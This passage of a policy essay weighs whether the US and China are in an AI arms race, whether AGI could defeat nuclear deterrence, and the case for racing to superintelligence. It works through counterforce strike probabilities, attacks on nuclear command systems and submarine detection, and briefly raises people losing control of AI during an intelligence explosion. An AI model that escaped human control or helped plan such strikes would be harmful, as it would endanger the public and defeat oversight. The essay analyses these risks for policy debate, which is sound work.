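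The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The largest AI data centres have more than 100,000 such chips, so the limit applies long before a customer could train a leading model. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American-owned companies.

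Denying chips to China does not count as an arms race under Wallace's definition, because it does not enlarge the United States' own forces. It does show that Washington treats computing power as a strategic resource, and it gives Beijing a reason to make its own chips. In that sense, each side is reacting to the other.

The rule's origins do not suggest that the US government believes a decisive weapon is at stake. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) recounts that the rule followed reports that officials had ignored chip smuggling. It appeared as Trump was leaving to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on one suspected smuggling route to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). A president who expected those chips to decide the balance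 of power would probably not have put trade relations first. If AGI came, its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would be the thing most worth protecting. Yet the rule also dropped an earlier, never enforced export control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.

### What China is planning

The AI policy in China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 focuses mainly on using the technology. The Communist Party's proposals for the plan, published in October 2025, call for AI throughout industry, research and public services, and for a leading position in industrial applications. Two months earlier, the government had set targets for its "AI Plus" programme that it could meet without AGI. It wants use of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

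Chinese military doctrine describes a move from "informatised" warfare, in which networks connect sensors, weapons and commanders, to "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps to run the whole system. In practice this means drones that operate together and software that helps commanders decide faster than the enemy. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", and the 2025 proposals call for faster development of unmanned, intelligent forces and of defences against them. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. This idea concerns machine speed, which even simple software can provide. The doctrine is good evidence of competition in military AI, but it provides little evidence about AGI.

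China's official defence budget grew by 7.2 per cent in 2025, the third year in a row at that rate, to about 1.78 trillion yuan (roughly $250 billion). Chinese inflation was close to zero, so real growth was about 7 per cent, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold for an arms race. The Pentagon thinks actual Chinese spending is well above the official figure, but hidden spending would change this result only if it grew faster than the official budget. China does not publish what its military spends on AI.

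Whether Beijing is pursuing AGI is disputed. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that Washington is chasing superintelligence while China concentrates on diffusion, spreading good, cheap AI through its economy and selling it abroad. It notes that China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's industrial robot installations and that developers have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the idea of an AI race may rest on basic misconceptions about Chinese priorities. American companies have used that idea to argue for military contracts and lighter regulation. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

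If that is right, some of the American push comes from lobbying at home, which Wallace's definition excludes. But a company can exaggerate a threat that is partly real, and there is evidence of Chinese interest in AGI. The party's Politburo called for attention to AGI in April 2023. DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory best known abroad, says that AGI is its goal, and Alibaba's chief executive set out a path to superintelligence in September 2025. Diffusion also pays for more research, so a state can pursue both diffusion and AGI. The public evidence therefore suggests that the state's policy is diffusion while some companies want AGI, but it does not show a Chinese crash programme. A secret one is possible, but it would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, and that would be hard to hide from the companies that also want them.

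Beijing has also refused to slow down. When American AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, Chinese officials saw an attempt by the United States "to assert its technological dominance", Leia Wang, a Carnegie Endowment scholar, told CBS News. Their suspicion had some basis, because Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued that democracies should keep their lead as large as possible so that they could slow down without losing it. Xi had also warned in June of a "loss of control" of AI. China's refusal is compatible with a race for AGI, but a country that wanted AI mainly for its factories would have refused too.

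### How far apart the two countries are

Wallace's definition requires rivals of roughly comparable strength, and whether the United States and China meet it in AI depends on the measure. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to an essay by Colin Kahl in Foreign Affairs.

Their models are much closer. Stanford University's AI Index found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular leaderboard where users compare answers shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated from several tests that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying from four to fourteen months. The Cipher Brief article puts the gap at two to three months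 but gives no source. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and a laboratory may have a better one it has not released.

The difference between these estimates matters if progress is as fast as the short forecasts assume. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, a country seven months behind has models that can handle tasks about 30 per cent as long as those its rival's models can handle. For a country two and a half months behind, the figure is about 65 per cent. Armed forces usually need years to put a new technology into service, much longer than even the larger gap, so a lead in models does not immediately give a country a lead in military power.

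### Several races, mostly commercial

Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre argue that talk of one race hides this difference. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, they describe five contests between the United States and China. The first is the race to invent, which includes the race for AGI. American companies lead it, but Kahl and Mitre think the lead is fragile because the best Chinese models are only months behind. Another is the race to use AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. They think China has a structural advantage in this race because the state can push commercial technology into military use, while American agencies buy slowly and resist change. The agreements with eight companies and the 30-day target are attempts to fix this weakness.

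Two of the contests are economic. In one, the two countries compete to build AI into manufacturing, where China benefits from its lead in industrial robots and "dark factories" that run without workers. In the other, they compete to supply the chips, data centres and technical standards that other countries use, and Kahl and Mitre warn that American companies neglect poorer countries. The last contest is a race to the bottom, in which each side cuts corners on safety because it fears delay. Kahl and Mitre want both governments to avoid this race and recommend narrow cooperation with China to do so.

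Only the race to put AI to military use resembles an arms race in Wallace's sense, and it does not require AGI. A country could also win one contest and lose another. If China built AI into its forces quickly while American companies kept the best models, each government could cite figures showing that it was falling behind and use them to ask for more money.

The race for AGI is mainly commercial. CEPA, a think tank, observes that the leading companies pursue profit and do not build weapons, and that revenue and market share are the best measures of their success. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. According to a Cipher Brief article, American technology companies plan to spend more than $500 billion a year on AI facilities, over ten times what the Pentagon has requested for AI infrastructure.

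A commercial race can still have military effects. Hegseth's strategy requires new contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use", and the June memorandum required agencies to ensure that suppliers cannot, without prior approval, switch off or alter a system that American forces depend on. A better commercial model can therefore reach the armed forces within weeks. A Chinese planner who sees a new American data centre cannot tell whether it will serve commercial customers or the armed forces, and it may well serve both. American planners have the same problem with Chinese companies. This is the kind of security dilemma that Scharre described, and it can get worse even if neither government sets out to build AGI as a weapon.

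### Russia and the middle powers

Russia is a minor competitor in building AI, although Vladimir Putin said as early as 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. It has adapted other countries' technology, and in September 2026 Defense One reported that it was using American-built AI for drones, cyberattacks and fake news. Russia matters to strategic stability mainly as a nuclear power that might fear another country's AGI.

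Middle powers are trying to build AI systems outside the rivalry between the United States and China, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. Some also provide infrastructure for that rivalry. Malaysia, for example, has data centres that Chinese companies use to access American chips, so it now faces the November export rule.

### How much of an arms race there is

The United States and China are rivals who watch each other's AI closely, and both are building AI into their forces. Each also reacts to the other to some extent, most clearly over chips. The evidence for abnormal growth in military spending is weaker. For the United States, it depends largely on money that Congress had not approved by November 2026, and much of the new spending on autonomy follows from the war in Ukraine. China's official budget is growing steadily but below Wallace's threshold of 10 per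 cent. If Congress passed the full American request and Chinese growth then rose above that threshold, the term "arms race" would fit, though it would describe drones, missiles and ships at least as much as AI.

No one has shown that the United States and China are in an arms race over AGI itself. Neither government has publicly committed military money to building AGI, and there is no public evidence that either has enlarged its forces because it expects the other to build it first. A committee set up by Congress is due to report on AGI, including what America's adversaries are doing about it, by 31 January 2027. The Pentagon must publish the unclassified part of the report, which may provide better evidence.

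## Could AGI give one state a decisive military advantage?

A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough for a state to impose its will on all rivals, including nuclear-armed ones. This would take much more than the lead of a few months that can win an AI company a market. People who think AGI could provide such an advantage usually point to some mix of five developments. AI that does the work of scientists could greatly speed up weapons research. AI could also break into a rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems through which leaders receive warning and order nuclear use. It could find the submarines and mobile missiles that now survive by hiding, or make missile defence nearly perfect. Finally, it could direct masses of drones and other autonomous weapons.

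Faster research could make all the others possible. Govind Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, suggests that AI-assisted research could produce sensors that locate submarines and more precise missile guidance. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, describes a scenario in which the American government leaps years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. Even with that lead, according to the essay, it would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

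### Why nuclear weapons are the main obstacle

James Fearon argues in detail against decisive advantage in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He starts from the economist Thomas Schelling's point, made in the 1960s, that a country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States. It would need a powerful ally to be safe from invasion if it had no nuclear weapons, but with them it can deter an invasion on its own. The United States has not been able to make it disarm, despite having a much larger arsenal.

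Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, in which size and strength matter most. He thinks a confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome.

AGI would therefore have to let its owner destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, or stop almost everything the rival launched. Fearon expects it to do neither. He objects to arguments that credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow, since no policy can guard against an unlimited threat. He looks instead for limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. A superintelligence could not predict a choice that a general makes by tossing a coin in a private room, because it would not have the information. It could not reliably forecast an operation that nobody can rehearse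 and in which thousands of uncertain steps affect one another. And even a brilliant weapon design would still have to go through factories, budgets and training, where people disagree and cooperation takes time.

### Destroying 200 missiles at once

The best evidence on the other side comes from *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), in which the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued that better accuracy and better sensors were already making nuclear forces easier to destroy. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Lieber and Press concluded that a plausible strike could destroy 200 silos.

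Accuracy matters so much because the distance at which an explosion destroys a hard target grows only with the cube root of its power. Halving the typical miss distance therefore helps as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Press points out in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* that the miss distance of American missiles has roughly halved twice since 1985, so a warhead with a sixty-fourth of the power could now destroy the same target. Smaller explosions set off above the ground would kill fewer civilians and cause little fallout, which might make a leader less reluctant to order them.

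The 90 per cent figure can be used to work out what such a strike would involve. If each warhead succeeds or fails independently, two warheads aimed at one silo destroy it with a probability of 1 − 0.1², or 99 per cent. Three destroy it with a probability of 99.9 per cent. (Planners used to avoid sending more than two, because the first explosions could wreck the warheads that followed, but Press thinks better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem.) With 400 warheads against 200 silos, the chance of destroying every missile is

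0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or about 13 per cent.

If an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 200 missiles, two survive on average, and there is about a one in three chance that three or more do. With 600 warheads, the chance of destroying all 200 rises to 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.995 per cent against each, or one failure in 20,000. Small arsenals are in more danger, since a 99 per cent success rate against each of 40 missiles gives a 67 per cent chance of destroying them all.

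A leader would also need a reason to trust these numbers. By a common statistical rule of thumb, it takes about 60,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that failures are rarer than one in 20,000. Nobody can run even one realistic trial against another country's real missiles, crews and commanders. AGI could build better simulations, but Fearon notes that it would be very hard to tell whether their forecasts were better or badly misleading. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani made a similar point on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and added that an attacker cannot test malware on the actual target either.

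The calculation also assumes that failures are independent. In practice they are often linked, which makes a perfect strike more likely but a failed one much worse. Suppose the strike depends on a single piece of software that has a 1 per cent chance of failing completely and otherwise works perfectly. Each missile still has a 99 per cent chance of being destroyed, and the average number of survivors is still two. But the chance of destroying all 200 is now 99 per cent rather than 13 per cent, and there is a 1 per cent chance that all 200 will be left ready to fire.

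An attack on command systems could stop all the surviving missiles at once, because a missile can't retaliate if it never receives a launch order. If such an attack had a 50 per cent chance of blocking orders to every surviving missile, the attacker's chance of escaping retaliation would rise from 13 per cent to about 57 per cent. If it had a 90 per cent chance, the figure would be about 91 per cent. In theory, a cyber attack could therefore make a bigger difference than another 200 warheads.

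### Cyber attack on command systems

An intruder in an NC3 system might hide an incoming attack from the warning centre, block the order to launch or disable the weapons themselves. The standard defence is an air gap, which keeps a system physically disconnected from outside networks. Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI would have no reliable way around one. Intruders have crossed air gaps before. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009, probably reached the plant on a USB stick. But it took years to prepare, and Iran replaced the centrifuges. Malware used in a disarming strike would have to work everywhere within the same few minutes.

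Some parts of a command system have to communicate, so an air gap can't protect all of it. Fearon suggests strong encryption combined with random code tables printed on paper. Britain has a simpler safeguard. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The crews can launch without a code from London, so cutting every link to a submarine would not disarm it.

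Any disruption would probably also be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact. Fearon says he has no answer if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the officers in charge, but adds that nuclear war might then be a lesser worry.

These systems are also vulnerable to physical attack, since radars and large antennas stand in known places where accurate missiles can hit them. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that decades of technological change have made nuclear arsenals, and especially NC3, less survivable. A government could prepare for such an attack by delegating launch authority to more junior officers, but this is also dangerous in a crisis. The 57 and 91 per cent figures show how much an attacker could gain by silencing a rival's forces, but nobody knows how likely that is to work, and an attacker couldn't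 find out without trying it.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Silos are the easiest targets because they never move. China and Russia also have missiles on large trucks, which an attacker has to find and track until a weapon arrives. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour. In that time a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres on open ground. The attacker could try to update the missile's aim in flight, but Press explains that American nuclear missiles generally do not rely on outside signals, partly because an enemy could interfere with the missile through a receiver. Because of this problem, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a disarming strike must work in real time. AI might sift satellite images quickly enough to find a truck,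 but destroying every truck at once is much harder.

Submarines are harder still to find. Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies mainly listen for them. A steel hull also disturbs the earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a detector must become eight times as sensitive to double its range. If detectors had a range of one kilometre, covering a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take more than 300,000 of them. With a range of ten kilometres it would take about 3,200, but each would need to be a thousand times as sensitive, and natural noise would be a thousand times as strong relative to the submarine's signal. The superconducting detectors that Pruet and colleagues discuss could help with the sensitivity, but a rival might notice thousands of them being put in the sea.

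Edward Geist of RAND argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that more data would not solve the problem by itself. Herbert Lin's review of the book, *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025), explains Geist's two main reasons. First, sensors may be faulty or deceived by the enemy, and analysts can't tell which data to ignore without a theory that doesn't come from the data. Second, the computing becomes harder as the number of sources grows.

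If a satellite sees 20 trucks on one pass and 20 on the next, there are about 2.4 billion billion ways to match the two sets of sightings. Software can find the best match without trying them all, but for three or more passes, no known method is both exact and fast in every case.

Lin points out that such results apply to the worst case. Real battlefields may be easier, and an approximate answer may be good enough. This is a serious objection to Geist for ordinary battles, but a weaker one for a disarming strike, because a method that tracks 98 out of 100 trucks leaves two free to fire.

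The hiding side can also use AI to make the search harder. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe "fog of war machines", programs that would plan decoys, false radio traffic and the placement of real equipment to confuse an enemy's software. The hider knows where its own forces are and can test its tricks on them, while the searcher has only partial data. But decoys don't protect a real target if the attacker hits it anyway, and a commander can't easily prove that the deception is working. As Press notes, even people who doubt AI's value to the searcher accept that confidence in the survival of nuclear forces will fall.

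The Cold War record supports Press more than Geist. At times the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, and the Soviet Union often didn't know how vulnerable its fleet was. A few years of faster research could produce the same situation. But the Soviet Union eventually learned about the problem, partly from John Walker, an American who spied for it, and built quieter submarines.

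If the oceans did become transparent, states would have other ways to protect their nuclear forces. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that China, Russia and the United States could keep missile submarines in large lakes, beyond the reach of enemy navies. Press recommends a mixture of silos and mobile forces, because hunting the mobile forces takes time and may alert the defender before the silos come under attack. He thinks a survivable deterrent is still feasible, though it requires more care than it used to.

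### Near-perfect missile defence

A missile shield has to work against thousands of fast objects at once. For most of a long-range missile's flight, its warheads coast through space, where there is no air to slow a light balloon more than a heavy warhead. Cheap decoys can therefore travel alongside the warheads. The main American defence against such missiles has 44 interceptors and has hit its target in little more than half of its tests.

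Sensors are improving quickly. Press says that new semiconductors have made American naval radars 35 times as sensitive. Because the strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, the radars can see about 2.4 times as far and search about six times the area. He thinks a few ships could eventually cover an area as large as the United States, though he doesn't expect an impenetrable shield.

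An imperfect shield can be enough if it only has to stop the missiles that survive a first strike. In the earlier example, 200 missiles each have a 1 per cent chance of surviving. Suppose each survivor carries one warhead and the defender gets two shots at it, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. The shield then raises the chance that no warhead gets through from 13 per cent to about 92 per cent. Without a first strike, the same shield would face all 200 missiles and let about eight through. Defence and counterforce are therefore more dangerous together than either is alone, which is one of Press's main points.

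Countermeasures further lower the chance that no warhead gets through. If each missile carries ten warheads, that chance falls to about 51 per cent, even if the attacker never runs out of interceptors. Good decoys would have a similar effect. A state can also use weapons that avoid the shield. Fearon mentions gliding weapons that change course in flight and missiles that enter a partial orbit and can approach from an unexpected direction. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to carry a nuclear warhead over long distances.

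The last resort Fearon describes is for a state to smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory and hide them there. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before attacking its airfields in June 2025, so the idea isn't absurd. But a hidden nuclear device might be found, stolen or set off by mistake, and it deters the rival only if the rival has reason to believe it is there. This option makes complete safety from attack hard to achieve, but it also makes the world much more dangerous. Fearon acknowledges that efforts to restore deterrence could bring new risks.

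### Conventional war

Even without disarming a nuclear rival, armies of autonomous weapons could defeat non-nuclear states, or seize territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to defend. Drones helped Azerbaijan defeat Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Fearon thinks AI-improved targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. The United States might use the same advantage to stop an invasion.

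But a lead is hard to exploit against an opponent who adapts. Weisiger observes that a competent enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect strategist would lose some of the time. Germany beat France in 1940 by sending its tanks through the Ardennes. If the French and British commanders had understood the plan sooner, they could have cut those forces off. AGI might have found the same plan, but carrying it out would still have been a gamble. Weisiger also expects early military AGI to have blind spots, as current AI does, and enemies would look for them.

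Production limits an autonomous force too. An army that uses 100,000 drones and loses 5 per cent of them a day needs 5,000 new ones daily to stay the same size. If its factories make only 2,000 a day, the force shrinks towards 40,000, even if the software flies the drones well. In Ukraine each side has answered the other's drones with jammers and nets, so the factories also have to keep changing what they make. Better AI could reduce losses and help design better factories, but workers or robots would still have to build the factories.

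Fearon guesses that AGI would favour the defender, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them. He makes an exception for a state that could remove every intruder from its own networks while disabling the enemy's networks, which might briefly give it a large advantage. He also suggests that when both sides fear hidden malware in their systems, neither can be sure a complex attack will work, which might make both more cautious.

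A state could win a war and still fail to achieve its political aims. The United States defeated the Iraqi army in three weeks in 2003 and then spent years failing to establish the political order it wanted. Robots might reduce the number of soldiers killed during an occupation, but they wouldn't make the population accept it.

### Could a lead compound?

Most of these limits assume that rivals have time to respond. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could upset mutual deterrence. The strongest reason to think so is that the lead might grow by itself. AI that improves research could help build better AI and a richer economy, which would pay for still more research. Pruet and colleagues note that AI models have tended to improve at many skills together, so the first developer to reach one important threshold may be the first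 to reach several. They leave open whether ten times as much computing power would let a country make discoveries decisively faster.

Whether a lead grows depends on how long rivals go without AGI. Suppose two economies are the same size, and AGI raises growth in one to 30 per cent a year while the other continues at 3 per cent. After five years the first is about three times as large, and after ten years about ten times. But if the second gets AGI two years later and then grows just as fast, the first stays about 1.6 times as large. With the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI estimated for Chinese models, the first stays only about 15 per cent larger. The gap would widen further only if growth kept accelerating or the leader stopped its rival from catching up.

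Even a lasting economic lead does not by itself give a state power over a nuclear-armed rival, as North Korea's survival shows. The richer state could buy more interceptors, sensors and warheads, and the arithmetic above suggests these would help most if it had all of them at once. The rival could spend its smaller budget on decoys and hidden missiles, which are often cheaper than the means of defeating them. Accuracy is also hard to monopolise. Lieber and Press wrote in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* that accuracy depends on widely available technology within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan.

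A temporary lead would be decisive only if the leading state used it in time, for example to disarm a rival or destroy the rival's AI laboratories. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes mutual sabotage in response to the fear that a state would use its lead this way. The United States had a temporary lead between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not attack the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and tested its own bomb a year later. The United States had only about fifty bombs in mid-1948, so a state with far greater superiority might behave differently. But that state would also face a rival that could already retaliate, which the Soviet Union could not do in 1948.

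Fearon's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that one state could gain lasting, general dominance. A large and varied arsenal could probably survive even a rival's big AI lead, provided its owner noticed the danger and had several years to respond. The argument is weaker when the target has only a few dozen missiles or doesn't know its submarines are being followed. An attacker might then have a real chance of success for a few years, but it couldn't measure that chance beforehand and might lose cities if it was wrong.

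## Should a state race to lead in military AI?

A government can buy drones and planning software without trying to be first to AGI. Katzke and Futerman object only to a race to superintelligence, not to an American policy of staying ahead of China in technology generally. Most of the dispute about racing concerns AGI or superintelligence, because advocates of a race think that whoever builds it first could win outright.

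Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define a racing state as one that shapes its AI policy mainly around reaching AGI before anyone else. Such a state avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. Racing makes sense only if AGI is feasible soon, if it gives whoever controls it power over everyone else, if it matters a great deal which state that is, and if some other state is racing or likely to start. Critics dispute that AGI would give a state such power and that other states are racing or likely to start, and argue that racing would be too dangerous even if all four assumptions were true.

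### Keeping a hostile rival from getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He argued that whoever leads will have a decisive military advantage, which an authoritarian government could use to make its rule permanent. His argument doesn't require certainty, because even a small chance of permanent subjection gives a government reason to make large sacrifices to avoid it.

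Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the advantage may depend on the size of the lead. If AI improved in numbered steps, a state at step 30 might be able to dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. If the best Chinese models are about seven months behind the American ones, as Epoch AI estimated, the loser of a race might be only a few steps behind and could catch up before the winner had turned its lead into weapons.

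AI could advance many steps in a few months if it began to improve itself very quickly, a process researchers call an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner expects one. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that people would also be most likely to lose control of AI during such an explosion, and if they did, no state would have the advantage. This weakens the case for racing but doesn't refute it, because a state might keep control and come out far ahead.

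The fear of permanent authoritarian rule also applies to the winner's own government. Katzke and Futerman argue that the few people controlling a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An obedient machine would not refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers can. An advocate of racing can answer that a country with courts and elections is still a safer owner than a dictatorship. That is plausible, but courts and legislators would find it hard to supervise the fast, secret project that a race would probably require.

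### Using a lead to buy time for safety

Aschenbrenner also argues that a "healthy lead" gives democracies a margin of error. The leading state could use part of its lead for alignment research and then negotiate international safety rules from a strong position. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, made a similar argument in September 2026, calling for a slower pace but wanting democracies to keep their lead. Amodei has particular reason to want more time because he thinks political institutions move slowly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared them to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

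Whether racing lengthens a state's lead depends on how its rival responds. Suppose the United States is on course to build a dangerous system in 29 months and China in 36. The United States then has a seven-month lead, during which it could pause and still be first. If it races and finishes in 18 months while China carries on as before, its lead grows to 18 months. But if China also speeds up and needs only 24 months, the lead is six months. Despite its great effort, the United States then has a slightly smaller lead than if neither country had raced, and both countries have the system a year earlier.

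Some of that time may be worth more than the rest, because researchers learn more about controlling powerful AI when they have it to study, and such systems could also do some of the safety research. Six months with a nearly superhuman model might teach researchers more than a year with today's models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is a reason to move forward, but they note that a race also shortens this more useful period. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each model before a new one replaces it.

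A lead is also useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. Much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which achieves little if the developer can't stop when a model fails. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that Washington would stop. They argue that the Trump administration has shown little concern about alignment while announcing that it seeks global dominance in AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's order to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment" supports their argument, although it concerned today's military systems, not superintelligence.

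They also find it unclear how Aschenbrenner's plan would end. The United States would have to build superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack. It would then have to frighten Beijing into accepting American safety rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable losses. A lead of a few months could plausibly allow time for some extra testing, but it is much harder to see how it would let the United States do either of those things.

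### How much is a lead worth if a rival can steal it?

A trained model is a file, so a spy who copies its weights gets the result of years of work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a scale that grades AI companies' security from one to five, where five means a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 most experts put the leading companies at two or three. A rival can also learn from a model without breaking in, by asking it a very large number of questions and training its own model on the answers.

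Theft does not always erase the whole lead. The thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it, and China is short of advanced chips. But uncertainty about theft makes a lead hard to use. In the earlier example, a government that believes it is 18 months ahead might pause for a year to do safety work. If a rival has secretly copied its latest model, the pause could let the rival take the lead. A government that knows this may decide not to pause, in which case its lead would not improve safety.

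Katzke and Futerman argue that better security would create another problem. Spies would let rivals keep up, but keeping spies out would give rivals who believe that superintelligence would leave them defenceless a stronger reason to attack the project. They see three ways out, each with a drawback. First, rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing and the United States would have no need to. Second, the project might stay secret, but the data centres and their electricity use would be hard to hide. Third, China might hold back from attacking because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither side would risk pausing for safety.

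The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Imperfect security can still delay a thief for six months, and a government may hesitate to attack a nuclear power over a project that might fail. Still, a lead protected by moderate security will be shorter than it appears.

### What if nobody returns the restraint?

Another argument for racing is that a state that holds back will be overtaken. The best precedent is biological weapons. President Richard Nixon gave up the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its own programme, which went on for about two decades. The treaty had no inspections that could have exposed it.

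Restraint also has a precedent. On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad and from its ships. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without a treaty. But by then the Soviet Union was falling apart, and its government worried about losing track of these weapons. Restraint worked because both governments wanted much the same thing, and it is difficult for a state to know in advance whether its rival does.

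Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they argue that American talk of a race could push it into one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made the same point a year earlier, arguing that when one state races, its opponent becomes more likely to conclude that it must race too. The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent support for each other.

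These critics may underestimate China's determination. Their evidence is mostly public, and a government that had decided to build a decisive weapon would have good reason to keep that secret. Some Chinese companies already want AGI, and Beijing has refused to slow down. China could also begin with a modest programme and speed up once AGI looked close. Rendall and colleagues argued in October that repeated loosening of American chip controls showed that Washington was not consistently racing either. A month later the Commerce Department tightened the controls on remote access to chips, which weakens that evidence.

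Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open what a state should do about a rival that is certain to race. They think the case is unrealistic, since no state is sure to race whatever others do. That may not reassure a defence minister, because a rival that is 80 per cent likely to race presents nearly the same problem. They raise one reason for restraint even when the rival is certain to race, which is that human extinction could be much worse than domination by a rival.

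A state can do some useful things whether or not its rival responds. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues want states to share solutions to alignment for the same reason, since no country gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. But a technique that makes a model more obedient can also make it more useful as a weapon. The United States could share the design of a lock without improving Soviet warheads, but safety and capability may be harder to separate in AI.

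### Does speed shorten the dangerous period?

Sarah Kreps favours speed because she considers the uncertain period before AGI the most dangerous, while most people who favour racing want to win. In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She argues that a faster and more open path to AGI would leave less time for such mistakes.

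Kreps thinks governments would need to see only companies' test results, the scale of their computing and some information about new models. She also expects AGI itself to help. A government could use it, for example, to estimate how the other side would interpret a blockade before imposing one. Rival governments would run their own systems but might agree on common methods, so that their forecasts started from similar assumptions.

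The weak point of this argument is that it calls for both speed and openness. A state that races to gain an advantage has a reason to hide its progress, and Kreps concedes that a state could lose out by being open while another kept its secrets. The volume's editors also ask whether competition would make transparency less likely. If it would, racing might shorten the period of ambiguity but make it worse while it lasted.

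Faster progress also makes intelligence on rivals go out of date sooner. If the capability of a rival's models doubles every year, a six-month-old estimate is too low by a factor of about 1.4. If it doubles every four months, the same estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.8. Since there is no agreed test for AGI, uncertainty about whether a rival has it may continue even after somebody announces it.

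Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. On that assumption, a faster path could remove a decade or more of uncertainty. If AGI arrives around 2030, a faster path would save much less time. Her argument then supports openness more than speed, because making the remaining years more transparent would probably do more good than shortening them.

### Cutting corners

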